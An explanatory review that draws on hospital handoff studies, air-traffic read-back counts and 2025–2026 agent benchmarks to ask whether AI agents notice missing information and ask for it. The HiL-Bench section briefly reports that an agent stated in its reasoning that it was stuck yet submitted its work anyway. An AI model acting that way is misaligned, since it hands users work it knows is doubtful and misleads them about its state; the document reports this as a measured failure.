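The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), a study of children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, the researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year. They reviewed 10,740 admissions, 5,516 before the change and 5,224 after it.

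Five days a week, a research nurse at each hospital reviewed all the ward's medical records, orders and incident reports, and collected further reports from nurses and residents (doctors in specialist training). Two physicians then classified each suspected error without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. An injury from medical care counted as a preventable adverse event if an error caused it, and as non-preventable if nobody had made an error.

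| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 | 36% lower |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | Not significant |

The better handoffs did not take significantly longer. Residents spent an average of 2.4 minutes per patient on spoken handoffs before the change and 2.5 minutes after it. They also spent about the same share of their time with patients and at the computer as before. However, the programme required three hours of workshops and simulation for residents, and senior doctors had to learn to observe handoffs and give feedback.

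Other writers often misreport these results. CRICO, an insurer that helped to fund an earlier study, says in its news item *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* that better handoffs can reduce medical errors by 30%, but that is the figure for preventable adverse events. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues, 2016) gives the fall in errors as 26%. Some later papers leave out "preventable" and say that "adverse events" fell by 30%. Preventable and non-preventable events together fell by about 21%.

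### How much of the fall was due to I-PASS

Starmer and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed over the same year could have contributed to the improvement. They acknowledge that this design can't prove that I-PASS was the cause, but they think it is the most likely explanation. Handoffs improved as errors fell, while injuries that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same. The lack of change in those injuries is quite persuasive, because a general change in the patients, or in how thoroughly nurses looked for injuries, would probably have affected preventable and unpreventable injuries alike.

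Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one hospital they fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and at another they rose from 22.1 to 26.0, though that rise could be chance. Without the hospital that improved most, the combined fall would have been about 17% instead of 23%, which is still a large effect.

The research nurses also knew whether they were collecting data before or after the change. The physicians who classified the incidents did not know, but they could judge only what the nurses had passed on. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 to none. Better handoffs might prevent some of these errors, but it is hard to see how they would prevent all of them. A change in how people recorded or sorted the errors seems at least as likely an explanation.

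Medication errors made up about half of all errors and did not fall significantly, which is a little surprising because drug orders are the standard use of read-back. Perhaps most medication errors happen when a doctor writes a prescription or a nurse gives a dose, rather than at the change of shift. Diagnostic errors clearly fell, which may be because doctors started the night knowing more about what was wrong with their patients.

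These results don't show the effect of the receiver's summary alone. The programme had seven parts: the I-PASS format, a workshop, role-play, a computer course, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign. Each hospital also built the format into its written handoff documents. Starmer and colleagues say they can't determine which parts mattered most because everything was introduced together.

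Research nurses listened to recordings of 207 handoff sessions to check whether receivers were reading back. They gave credit if the receiver completed all or most of the read-back with little need for correction. Read-back became significantly more common at all nine hospitals, but so did statements of how sick each patient was, and most hospitals also improved on summaries, task lists and contingency plans. The fall in errors could therefore have come entirely from outgoing doctors giving better information. Three hospitals improved their read-back without a significant fall in errors, so more read-back evidently didn't guarantee a fall, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest one at a single hospital.

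### Later studies

In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) report adapting the I-PASS handoff format for surgical patients at two trauma centres. They examined 705 electronic handoffs, from before the change to 18 months after it, and found that eight of nine elements improved significantly. Rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients admitted before the change and the 972 admitted after it.

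This is weaker evidence against I-PASS than it may seem. The study had less than a fifth as many patients as Starmer and colleagues had admissions, and patients can be readmitted for many reasons unrelated to handoffs. Stenquist and colleagues couldn't afford research nurses to look for errors directly. They also introduced the format by email, with reminders, and scored only what the sender had written. The receiver's summary was not among the nine elements, so the study didn't test it.

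However, it is a useful warning about measuring forms instead of results. Stenquist and colleagues note that their scoring measures whether a handoff contains an item, not whether the item is accurate. In a survey six months after the change, 60% of staff said it had reduced errors and near misses. They may have been right, but the patients' records did not show a reduction.

Osman and colleagues measured the receiver's part of the handoff separately from the sender's at a hospital in Dongola, Sudan. They watched 37 handoffs before any training, 74 after a first round of workshops and checklists, and 86 after further training. After the first round, the sender's part improved but the receiver's part nearly disappeared. The receiver's part recovered after the further training.

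| Share of handoffs | Before training | After first training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender gave a summary statement | 10.8% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Sender planned for what might happen | 16.2% | 35.1% | 97.7% |
| Receiver summed up what they had heard | 37.8% | 2.7% | 88.4% |
| Receiver asked questions | 0% | 2.7% | 80.2% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that junior doctors may hesitate to question or repeat what a senior colleague has told them. Alternatively, receivers may have felt less need to check information once it reached them in good order. Improving the message did not improve the checking, and the hospital had to train people in that specifically. The observers knew that an audit was under way, doctors may have behaved better while being watched, and nobody measured patient outcomes.

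Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, tried a written version of I-PASS with experienced hospital doctors and other senior clinicians. In a survey, 79% of those who answered were satisfied with shift handoffs, but staff used the written tool only 45% of the time and dropped it when the pilot ended. In interviews with 13 of the staff, interviewees objected to filling in the form for every patient, including stable ones. Some suspected that the night staff never read it. Several preferred the hospital's chat system, because a colleague could reply and confirm they had received the message. They wanted to reserve written handoffs for patients who might get worse or needed follow-up.

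The emergency staff interviewed by Heilman and colleagues also worried about time. Most agreed that the receiver should wait until the end and then summarize each patient in one or two sentences, instead of stopping after each one. This is quicker, but the receiver has to remember more, and one participant warned that it was easy to mix up the plans for different patients.

A better design, such as a stepped-wedge trial, would separate the effect of the programme from whatever else was changing at the time. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers randomly choose the order in which hospitals start a programme, then compare those that have started with those still waiting in the same months. Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in three waves, but they analysed the results as a before-and-after comparison.

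Most other researchers have also compared results before and after a change. *Daily handover in surgery*, a 2024 systematic review, covers 41 studies of attempts to improve handoffs between surgical doctors, and 38 of them (about 93%) made this comparison. The studies scored 53% for quality on average. The reviewers counted 55 different outcomes, including 27 about the handoff process and only 12 about patients. More than a quarter of the studies changed only a document, so they provide little evidence about what receivers should say.

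Newer work has not yet solved the problem. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026), another audit from Sudan, compares handoffs before and after training. *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation*, a 2026 review of nursing handoffs for children, also had to draw on studies of doctors and of adult wards. It notes that most of the evidence for SBAR, a popular alternative to I-PASS, comes from such studies. So there is reasonable evidence that a full handoff programme can reduce errors, at least on children's wards, but no good estimate of how much the receiver's summary contributes.

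### What carries over to software

The 3.5% error rate does not apply to AI agents, because it comes from people taking down messages by telephone. Only tests on agents can show how often they misread a typed instruction. The method of calculation is still useful. A company that knows how long a restatement takes and how many mistakes restatements expose can calculate the time spent per mistake caught and compare it with the damage such a mistake would cause.

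The 12.8 seconds applies only when the user is still present, because the ward had already answered the telephone and the repetition did not interrupt anyone a second time. An agent that stops an hour into its work is more like the laboratory in the study by Harris and colleagues, which was trying to find someone who could confirm the result. Their solution was to call the person who had dealt with the patient most recently. Similarly, an agent with a question about customer records might do better to ask the last person who worked on them than the manager who nominally owns them, provided the last person has the authority to decide.

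The hospitals where errors fell by 23% changed both sides of the conversation, trained everyone involved and watched them carry out the changes. Nobody measured the separate effect of restating the task, so the 23% figure isn't evidence for adding that step alone to an AI agent. The agent's users also won't have practised the hear-back.

The parts of a handoff that the sender supplies may be just as useful. In Dongola, before any training, every handoff that Osman and colleagues observed included a to-do list, but only 22% covered how sick the patient was and 16% included a plan for what might happen. The manager's instruction about the customer records has similar gaps. When dangers and exceptions matter, an agent could ask the user about them, for instance whether there are any records it must not touch. That might prevent more mistakes than repeating the task back, though this is a guess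 based on hospital practice, not a finding about software.

The complaints that Kapuria and colleagues heard are also a reason not to require a full restatement of every task. Doctors were willing to spend time on the patients they worried about but resented spending it on the others. If an agent restates a routine file search in as much detail as a mass deletion, its user will probably learn to ignore both restatements.

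The missing experiment is easy to run with software. A company can have its agent restate a randomly chosen half of its tasks, leave everything else the same, and count the mistakes in each half. This is harder to run in a hospital, because doctors who have learned to sum up a handoff can't drop the habit for every second patient.

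## Simulated emergencies and recorded teamwork

The I-PASS trials could not separate the effect of the receiver's summary from that of the rest of the programme. Simulations and recordings come closer to doing so, because researchers can note how the receiver answered each message and check what the receiver then knew or did.

### Repeating a fact and knowing it later

Researchers ran 88 simulated crises to find out whether doctors who repeat a fact are more likely to know it afterwards. They began each one by giving recovery-room nurses and anaesthetic assistants several facts about the patient. The patient then got worse, and the staff called an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. The researchers used video to note each time somebody mentioned one of the facts, and whether the anaesthetist repeated it, gave some other spoken reply or said nothing.

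Anaesthetists who repeated a fact were 8.27 times as likely to know it as those who said nothing, and those who gave another spoken reply were 3.16 times as likely. These are probably odds ratios, because as ratios of probabilities they would mean that anaesthetists who said nothing knew at most 12% of the facts. With odds ratios, if silent anaesthetists knew half the facts, those who repeated them would know about 89% and those who gave another reply about 76%.

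"OK" is weak evidence of understanding because it fits almost anything the listener might have heard. Suppose a nurse says that the patient is allergic to penicillin. An anaesthetist who misheard this as "the patient has been given penicillin" would also reply "OK". To repeat the fact, the anaesthetist must have heard it and remembered it at least briefly, and the nurse can notice if the anaesthetist repeats it incorrectly. Saying it aloud may also help the anaesthetist remember it.

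However, the anaesthetists decided for themselves which facts to repeat. A doctor who is paying close attention will probably repeat more and remember more, even if repetition does nothing for memory. Doctors are also more likely to repeat and remember an allergy than a minor detail. To measure the effect of repetition, researchers would have to tell some anaesthetists to repeat everything and let the others reply as they liked.

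### Timing orders in trauma rooms

*Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (2017), by El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues, measured how long teams took to carry out spoken orders. Two reviewers watched videos of 89 emergencies at a US children's trauma centre and timed 387 orders from team leaders. The average order took 3.85 minutes to complete. Teams used closed-loop communication for 101 orders and completed these significantly faster than the rest.

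The hazard ratio was 3.6 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3), so at any given moment the team was completing outstanding closed-loop orders at 3.6 times the rate of other outstanding orders. El-Shafy and colleagues describe closed-loop orders as completed "3.6 times sooner", which sounds like a ratio of completion times. The hazard ratio equals that ratio only if the chance of completing an order stays constant while it is outstanding, which is unlikely for a task such as placing an intravenous line.

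The closed loop may well save time. Leaders directed only a third of their orders to a particular person, and a reply at least settles who will do the job. But a nurse with free hands next to the leader can both answer and act immediately, while a busy nurse across the room may do neither. Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024), in *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, also cite evidence that trauma teams close the loop more often in the most serious cases, when everyone is likely to be hurrying. Each team also gave several orders for the same patient, so the 387 orders were not independent.

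The kind of order doesn't explain the whole difference. El-Shafy and colleagues analysed each kind separately and found that closed-loop orders were faster for drugs, intravenous lines and laboratory tests, according to *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams and its impact* (Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025). They found no significant difference for intravenous fluids.

Aaberg and colleagues searched for studies of how leaders' communication affects emergency teams and found eight, none of them a randomised trial. In one, Härgestam and colleagues watched 16 teams treat a simulated trauma patient. Teams whose leaders used closed-loop communication were more likely to decide on surgery within 15 minutes. The hazard ratio was 3.88, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 14.69, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Maiga and colleagues studied 441 real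 patients at 19 trauma centres. Patients moved on to the next phase of care sooner when the leader scored well for communication, which included closing the loop, but the study detected no link between the score and deaths.

### How seldom teams close the loop

Hospitals widely teach closed-loop communication, but El-Shafy and colleagues found it in only 26% of orders. Walesby and colleagues cite a similar rate at a veterinary teaching hospital, where staff used it in 6 of 22 events. Aaberg and colleagues report that in the real pediatric emergencies Wolfgang and colleagues recorded, only 6% of leaders' announcements to the team received a response.

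Fornander and colleagues transcribed everything that trauma teams at a Swedish hospital said during four real cases and four simulated ones. Closed loops accounted for 3.6% of utterances in real care and 7.7% in simulation. The difference was larger for utterances about tasks, at 2.0% and 9.6%. These percentages are much lower than 26% partly because they are shares of everything people said, including questions and comments, not just orders. Even so, 278 utterances in the real cases assigned a task, while only 13 utterances about tasks belonged to a closed loop.

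Confirmations were the most common kind of utterance in real care, at 17%, but most were just "yes" or "OK". Fornander and colleagues suggest that staff may have closed more loops in simulation because they knew somebody was assessing them. The simulated patients also needed more urgent treatment, which could also explain the difference, and eight cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Leaving out some of the repetition may be sensible, because people in the same room can see whether a colleague has picked up the right syringe.

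Senders also often omit the final step, confirming the receiver's reply. In simulated resuscitations run by Walesby and colleagues, before any team had received special training, senders did this in only 50 of the 129 exchanges in which the receiver replied. In the other 79, nobody could tell from the conversation whether the sender had checked the reply.

Teams repeated orders much more often in *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025). At a trauma centre in Milwaukee, an observer heard staff repeat 73.5% of medication orders. Ryan and colleagues counted any audible repetition as closed-loop communication, even if the leader didn't confirm it, which probably explains part of the difference.

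More worryingly, they found that staff repeated incomplete orders. Only 14.1% of the medication orders included the drug's name, the dose and the route, such as by vein or into a muscle. Many left out the route because everyone assumed it was by vein, but a quarter didn't name the drug. None of the 21 orders for blood specified both the product and the blood type, and 11 specified neither, but staff still repeated 13 of the 21.

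The hospital had begun the study after an incomplete order led staff to give O-positive blood to a young woman whose type was O-negative, a mistake that can endanger later pregnancies. If someone had answered "hang a unit of blood" with "I'm hanging a unit of O-positive," the leader might have caught the mistake. Repeating the order word for word would not have prevented it, because the order didn't specify a blood type.

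### What training changes

Training seems better at stopping people from ignoring messages than at making them repeat what they hear. Ulmer, Lutz and colleagues (2022), in *Communication Patterns During Routine Patient Care in a Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, observed 15 nurses at a Swiss hospital before and after an afternoon of simulated emergencies. In one, the doctor leading the team wore a blindfold, so the nurses had to say everything aloud.

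| Response to a message | One month before | One month after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Non-verbal, such as a nod | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Spoken, without repetition | 75% | 78% | 76% |
| Read-back | 4% | 5% | 5% |

The fall in unanswered messages was significant, but the change in read-backs was not. Ulmer and colleagues classify any spoken reply as reliable communication, which seems generous because the sender learns little from an "OK". The study had no untrained comparison group, and other staff on the ward were taking the same training. The nurses also knew somebody was watching them, though not why.

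Walesby and colleagues tested the blindfold in a small randomised trial with ten teams of four. Each team treated a dummy dog in four scenarios, and six of the team leaders wore a blindfold in the third. In the fourth scenario, when no one was blindfolded, those six teams completed a median of 9.5 closed loops, compared with 6.5 in the other four teams. But they also talked more, and the share of loops they completed, among those in which the receiver replied, was only slightly higher (55% compared with 50%). The blindfold made no significant difference to how soon teams started chest compressions or breathing for the dog, and nobody tested whether the habit lasted beyond that session.

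### Wrong read-backs on the radio

Air-traffic recordings are the best measure of how often people fail to notice a wrong read-back. Unlike the hospital laboratories' counts, they include the mistakes the listener missed, because a third person can compare what the controller said with what the pilot repeated and hear whether the controller corrected any error.

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) did this for flights between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered the busier airspace around airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) made a smaller count with recordings from 2016. The table also includes a similar count from ten airport towers.

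| Recordings | Hours | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, eight US centres | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Airport towers | About 48 | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Approach and departure | 48 | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| En route, Kansas City | 10 | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Altogether, pilots gave 136 wrong read-backs to 22,598 instructions, or about one in 166. Controllers missed 44 of the 136, or 32%. The tower figures probably understate how often pilots misunderstood, because pilots answered about a third of the tower's messages with only "roger" or a click of the microphone, which cannot reveal a mistake. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that pilots around airports gave full read-backs more than 82% of the time in 2004, up from 60% in the 1996 study.

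Controllers miss some kinds of mistake more than others. Around airports, they missed 16 of 29 wrong headings and 5 of 10 wrong speeds, but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes and 5 of 21 wrong radio frequencies. Cardosi, Brett and Han suggest that a wrong altitude or frequency stands out because controllers assign the same ones all day. In one exchange, a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot replied "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading", and the controller didn't notice. Both numbers were correct, but the pilot had swapped them. A manager reading an agent's restatement might spot an unfamiliar database but overlook a cutoff date that is wrong by a year.

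Long instructions also cause more mistakes. In the 1993 recordings, instructions with at least five pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the wrong read-backs. An agent can reread a long instruction, so this may not apply in the same way. The finding is a better argument for keeping the agent's restatement short, because a person has to check it.

According to Cardosi, Brett and Han, some pilots who are unsure what they heard read back their best guess and hope that the controller will correct it. Pilots in the same recordings made 127 requests for controllers to repeat all or part of a message. Asking is safer when a pilot is unsure, because the controller has to answer a question but may let a wrong guess pass. For the same reason, an agent that is unsure which of two interpretations of a task is right is safer asking than restating only one of them.

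Other counts are much worse. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) mentions a study of approach control in which 6% of read-backs were wrong and controllers missed 92% of the errors. Chen and colleagues note that different methods may explain why the counts differ. A strict enough definition of an error could easily produce such high figures, because most read-backs differ from the instruction in ways that controllers rightly ignore. In one exchange at Kennedy Airport in New York, for example, the pilot left out an instruction to turn right, and the controller didn't correct the omission. Chen and colleagues suggest that turning right may have been the only sensible way to reach the destination.

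Missed errors rarely cause an accident or even a close call. Chen and colleagues estimate that one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without authorisation) occurs for every 163,000 errors that tower controllers miss. The estimate is rough because it assumes one wrong read-back an hour on each frequency, while the tower recordings contained one every two and a half hours. But the risk would be tiny even if it were several times higher. Some pilots misspeak and then do the right thing. Controllers also keep watching the aircraft after the conversation ends, whereas an agent working alone overnight may have nobody watching it.

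### When the receiver is a language model

A pilot's repetition is useful evidence because pilots can mishear or forget an instruction. A language model can copy the manager's typed words perfectly whether it is going to archive the records or delete them, so the copy is no more informative than "OK". Paraphrasing the request as "tidy the outdated client entries" doesn't help either, because the paraphrase is just as vague.

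If the agent instead states the action it intends, the manager can reject a wrong one. Suppose the agent misreads one request in five, and the manager approves every correct restatement and a third of the wrong ones, which is roughly the share of errors that controllers miss. Once she approves a restatement, the chance that the agent has misread her request falls from 20% to about 8%, whereas it stays at 20% if the agent only repeats her words.

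A manager may do better than a controller, despite her lack of training, because she isn't handling a dozen aircraft and can reread the message.

Software can do some of the read-back checking in aviation. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes earlier work in which an automatic system detected 81% of read-back errors in recordings of real flights. Newer systems use language models, which can compare meanings as well as words. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a pilot read back heading 330 as "30". Another part of the system accepted this, but the language model flagged it. The language model also accepted a correct read-back that the other part had rejected because the pilot used different words. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) has models classify the type of error and its risk, while ignoring harmless hesitations such as "ehm".

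These systems can check against the controller's instruction, which contains the right answer. An agent's checker would often have no such answer to check against. A second model could notice that the agent had written "sales database" when the manager wrote "billing database". But if the manager named no database, the second model would also have to guess, and might make the same guess as the agent, so the choice would have to be checked with her or against a record of what she wants.

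Even a correct restatement doesn't guarantee the right action. Cardosi, Brett and Han describe a pilot who read back the right radio frequency and then dialled the wrong one. An agent could likewise say it will archive the records and then write a command that deletes them. Software can reduce this risk by generating the restatement from the command itself. The agent could prepare the command, show the manager what the command would do, how many records it would affect and a few of their names, and then run exactly that command once she approves.

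## Benchmarks: do agents notice what is missing and ask?

Trauma teams and pilots know they should check what they heard, even when they don't. To find out whether AI agents check, researchers can remove a fact from an instruction, keep everything else the same, and record whether the agent asks for the fact, finds it or makes it up. In tests from 2025 and 2026, even the best agents failed to ask about much of what they needed to know. Pushing them to ask more often helped, but it also tended to produce unnecessary questions.

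### Removing a fact from a task that agents can do

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, published LHAW in February 2026. They built it from three existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). MCP-Atlas covers the use of software tools, SWE-Bench Pro covers repairs to real code, and TheAgentCompany is the simulated software company they had studied to find their four kinds of missing information. They kept only tasks that agents could at least partly complete with full instructions, because otherwise an agent might fail when a task was too hard, even if it asked for the missing information.

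A language model then divided each instruction into small pieces, such as a file name or a date range. It scored each piece for how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one. The best pieces to remove are hard to guess and damaging to get wrong. The name of an output file is one example because the agent has no way to discover it, while an agent can often find an input file by listing a folder's contents.

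These scores are only predictions. In one task, the agent has to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. Pu and colleagues removed the words about the calculation, but left the two files and an instruction to create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". A sensible agent could probably work out the rest. They therefore ran agents several times on each shortened instruction and sorted the gaps by what happened:

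- A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if some attempts succeed but the attempts end in different results.
- It is benign if the agent reliably fills the gap and succeeds every time.

In the customer-records example, leaving out the database's name would probably be outcome-critical if the company had ten similar databases, and benign if it had only one. The labels also depend on the agents, because a more capable agent might find a written rule that the others overlooked, making an outcome-critical gap harmless without asking anyone.

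The finished test has 285 shortened instructions, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The agent can send questions to Pu and colleagues' simulated user, a language model that has the missing facts. The model answers questions about the removed pieces and tells the agent to use its own judgement about anything else.

### How much asking helped

The main score is pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three independent attempts succeeds. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100 with full instructions, partly because Pu and colleagues had kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models could solve. When one piece of the instructions was removed, its score fell to 60.5, and the model regained 13.2 points by asking. When two were removed, the score fell to 38.7, and the model regained 41.9 points.

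After asking, Opus 4.5 did better with two pieces missing (80.6%) than with one (73.7%). Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to contribute when more is missing. An agent may also notice more readily that an instruction is incomplete when it lacks two pieces. But the percentages imply only 38 tasks with one piece removed, so the gain of 13.2 points amounts to five tasks.

The table combines all 100 shortened MCP-Atlas tasks, with scores from February 2026.

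| Model | Full instructions | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, with questions | Attempts with a question | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% | 0.15 |

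Out of 100 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each solved 32 more when they could ask questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions, or about 6 per extra task solved, while GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480, or about 15 per extra task.

Nearly all the benefit of asking came from outcome-critical gaps, where it raised Opus 4.5's score from 14 to 70. On divergent gaps, the score rose only from 73 to 77. The theory of the value of information predicts this difference, which is a good sign that the gaps were sorted correctly.

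A high gain per question doesn't prove good judgement, because an agent can achieve it by asking only in the most obvious cases. On the code repairs, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and solved no more tasks than before. GPT-5.2, whose frequent questions looked wasteful on MCP-Atlas, asked in 81% of attempts. Its score rose 22 points to 91, slightly above its score on the original tasks.

A better measure is how much the next few questions add. Pu and colleagues came close to measuring this when they varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The model asked 124 questions when they described a busy executive, 186 when they said nothing about the user, and 266 when they said the user was waiting to answer. Asking raised the average share of intermediate checks it passed by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 percentage points respectively. So the first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, while the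 next 80 added only 2.3.

They also had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions. The most common was combining several questions into one, which may not be a fault, since it interrupts the user less often.

### Vague words and missing words

Pu and colleagues base their finding that vague wording can mislead an agent more than a plain omission on Gemini 3 Flash's results in the simulated company. The model scored 29.6 when they deleted details and 19.2 when they replaced them with vague phrases. For example, one original instruction gave the exact colour code for a header row. The version with the detail deleted said only to change the colour, while the vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue", which sounds as though somebody has already chosen the shade.

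Huang and colleagues found the opposite in October 2026. They tested five models on 48 tasks, running each model in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). On average, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether the information concerned the goal, the context or the constraints.

The two results may be compatible. An ambiguous instruction often has only a few possible meanings, so a guess has a fair chance of being right. But a phrase like "the file" may not narrow the choice at all. If so, the manager's "clean up" is less dangerous than her "old", because "clean up" suggests a few actions, while "old" could mean any number of years.

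### From noticing a gap to using the answer

An agent may fail to use a missing fact because it didn't notice the gap, asked a bad question or ignored the answer. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested these steps separately in *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They took 500 bug reports for real software, each detailed enough for an expert to work from, and had GPT-4o rewrite them as short summaries that left out most of the code samples and error messages.

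The researchers tested whether agents noticed the gaps by giving them a random mix of full reports and summaries. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and never about a full report. The neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt said asking was critical to success.

| Model | Asked about full reports (neutral) | Failed to ask about summaries (neutral) | Asked about full reports (strong) | Failed to ask about summaries (strong) |
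|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with the stronger prompt. Llama 3.1 started asking about almost everything, DeepSeek-V2 asked less, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. But most of the models still failed to identify which reports lacked information, even though the summaries looked very different from the full reports. A company that wants its agent to ask more questions can't assume that adding a sentence to the prompt will work.

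The researchers then required the agents to ask questions. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four per report and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but by an automatic measure, the answers gave both nearly the same amount of information. The Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the program that someone reporting a bug would be unlikely to know.

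Every model fixed more faults with the user's answers than from the summaries alone. With the answers, Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with the full reports, while Llama 3.1's was only 54% of its own. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes got the location of a file from the user and then searched the code for it anyway, which wasted the time the user had spent answering.

### Recognising a gap and saying nothing

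Language models can recognise ambiguity without mentioning it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, May 2026) tested ten older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous, but when given the same questions to answer, it asked for clarification on 0.3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%.

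The word "knowing" slightly overstates GPT-4.1's ability. It also called 52% of the clear questions ambiguous, so its judgement was only weak evidence either way. Asking a model to look for ambiguity probably makes it find more. Still, a model with even a weak ability to spot ambiguity could have asked about more than two questions out of 575.

Su and Cardie then gave the models relevant passages from Wikipedia. The models answered more questions correctly but asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o also became worse at recognising ambiguity when asked about it directly, falling from 80% to 62%. A model can learn from the passages who played Annie in 1982, but not which film the user had in mind. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that the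 question is answerable.

If agents behave the same way, this is a serious problem, because they constantly collect context. An agent that has just read forty pages about the sales database may be more likely to assume the manager meant that one.

Su and Cardie tested single questions where a wrong answer does little harm, but agents also fail to act on their doubts in longer tasks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) examined agents' failed attempts to write code and database queries. In 45% of one type of failure, Claude Opus 4.6 stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

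### Counting needless questions too

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything. To discourage this, Trinh and colleagues, who also work at Scale AI, score both kinds of error. Each of their 300 tasks contains three to five gaps, many of which come to light only once the agent is working. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that address a real gap. Their score, Ask-F1, combines the two:

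Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is high only when recall and precision are both high. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table gives pass@3 with full information, pass@3 when the agent had to ask for what was missing, and Ask-F1. All scores are percentages from April 2026.

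| Model | Queries: full | Queries: had to ask | Queries: Ask-F1 | Code: full | Code: had to ask | Code: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

These falls are large partly because of the test's design. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so one with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that agents almost never get past by guessing, so the test doesn't measure how often a guess would be good enough in ordinary work.

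Ask-F1 also doesn't reliably predict which model will complete the most tasks. On code, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but completed the most tasks. Its many needless questions lowered its score but didn't stop it from passing. Whether those questions were worth asking depends on the user's time, which Ask-F1 doesn't measure.

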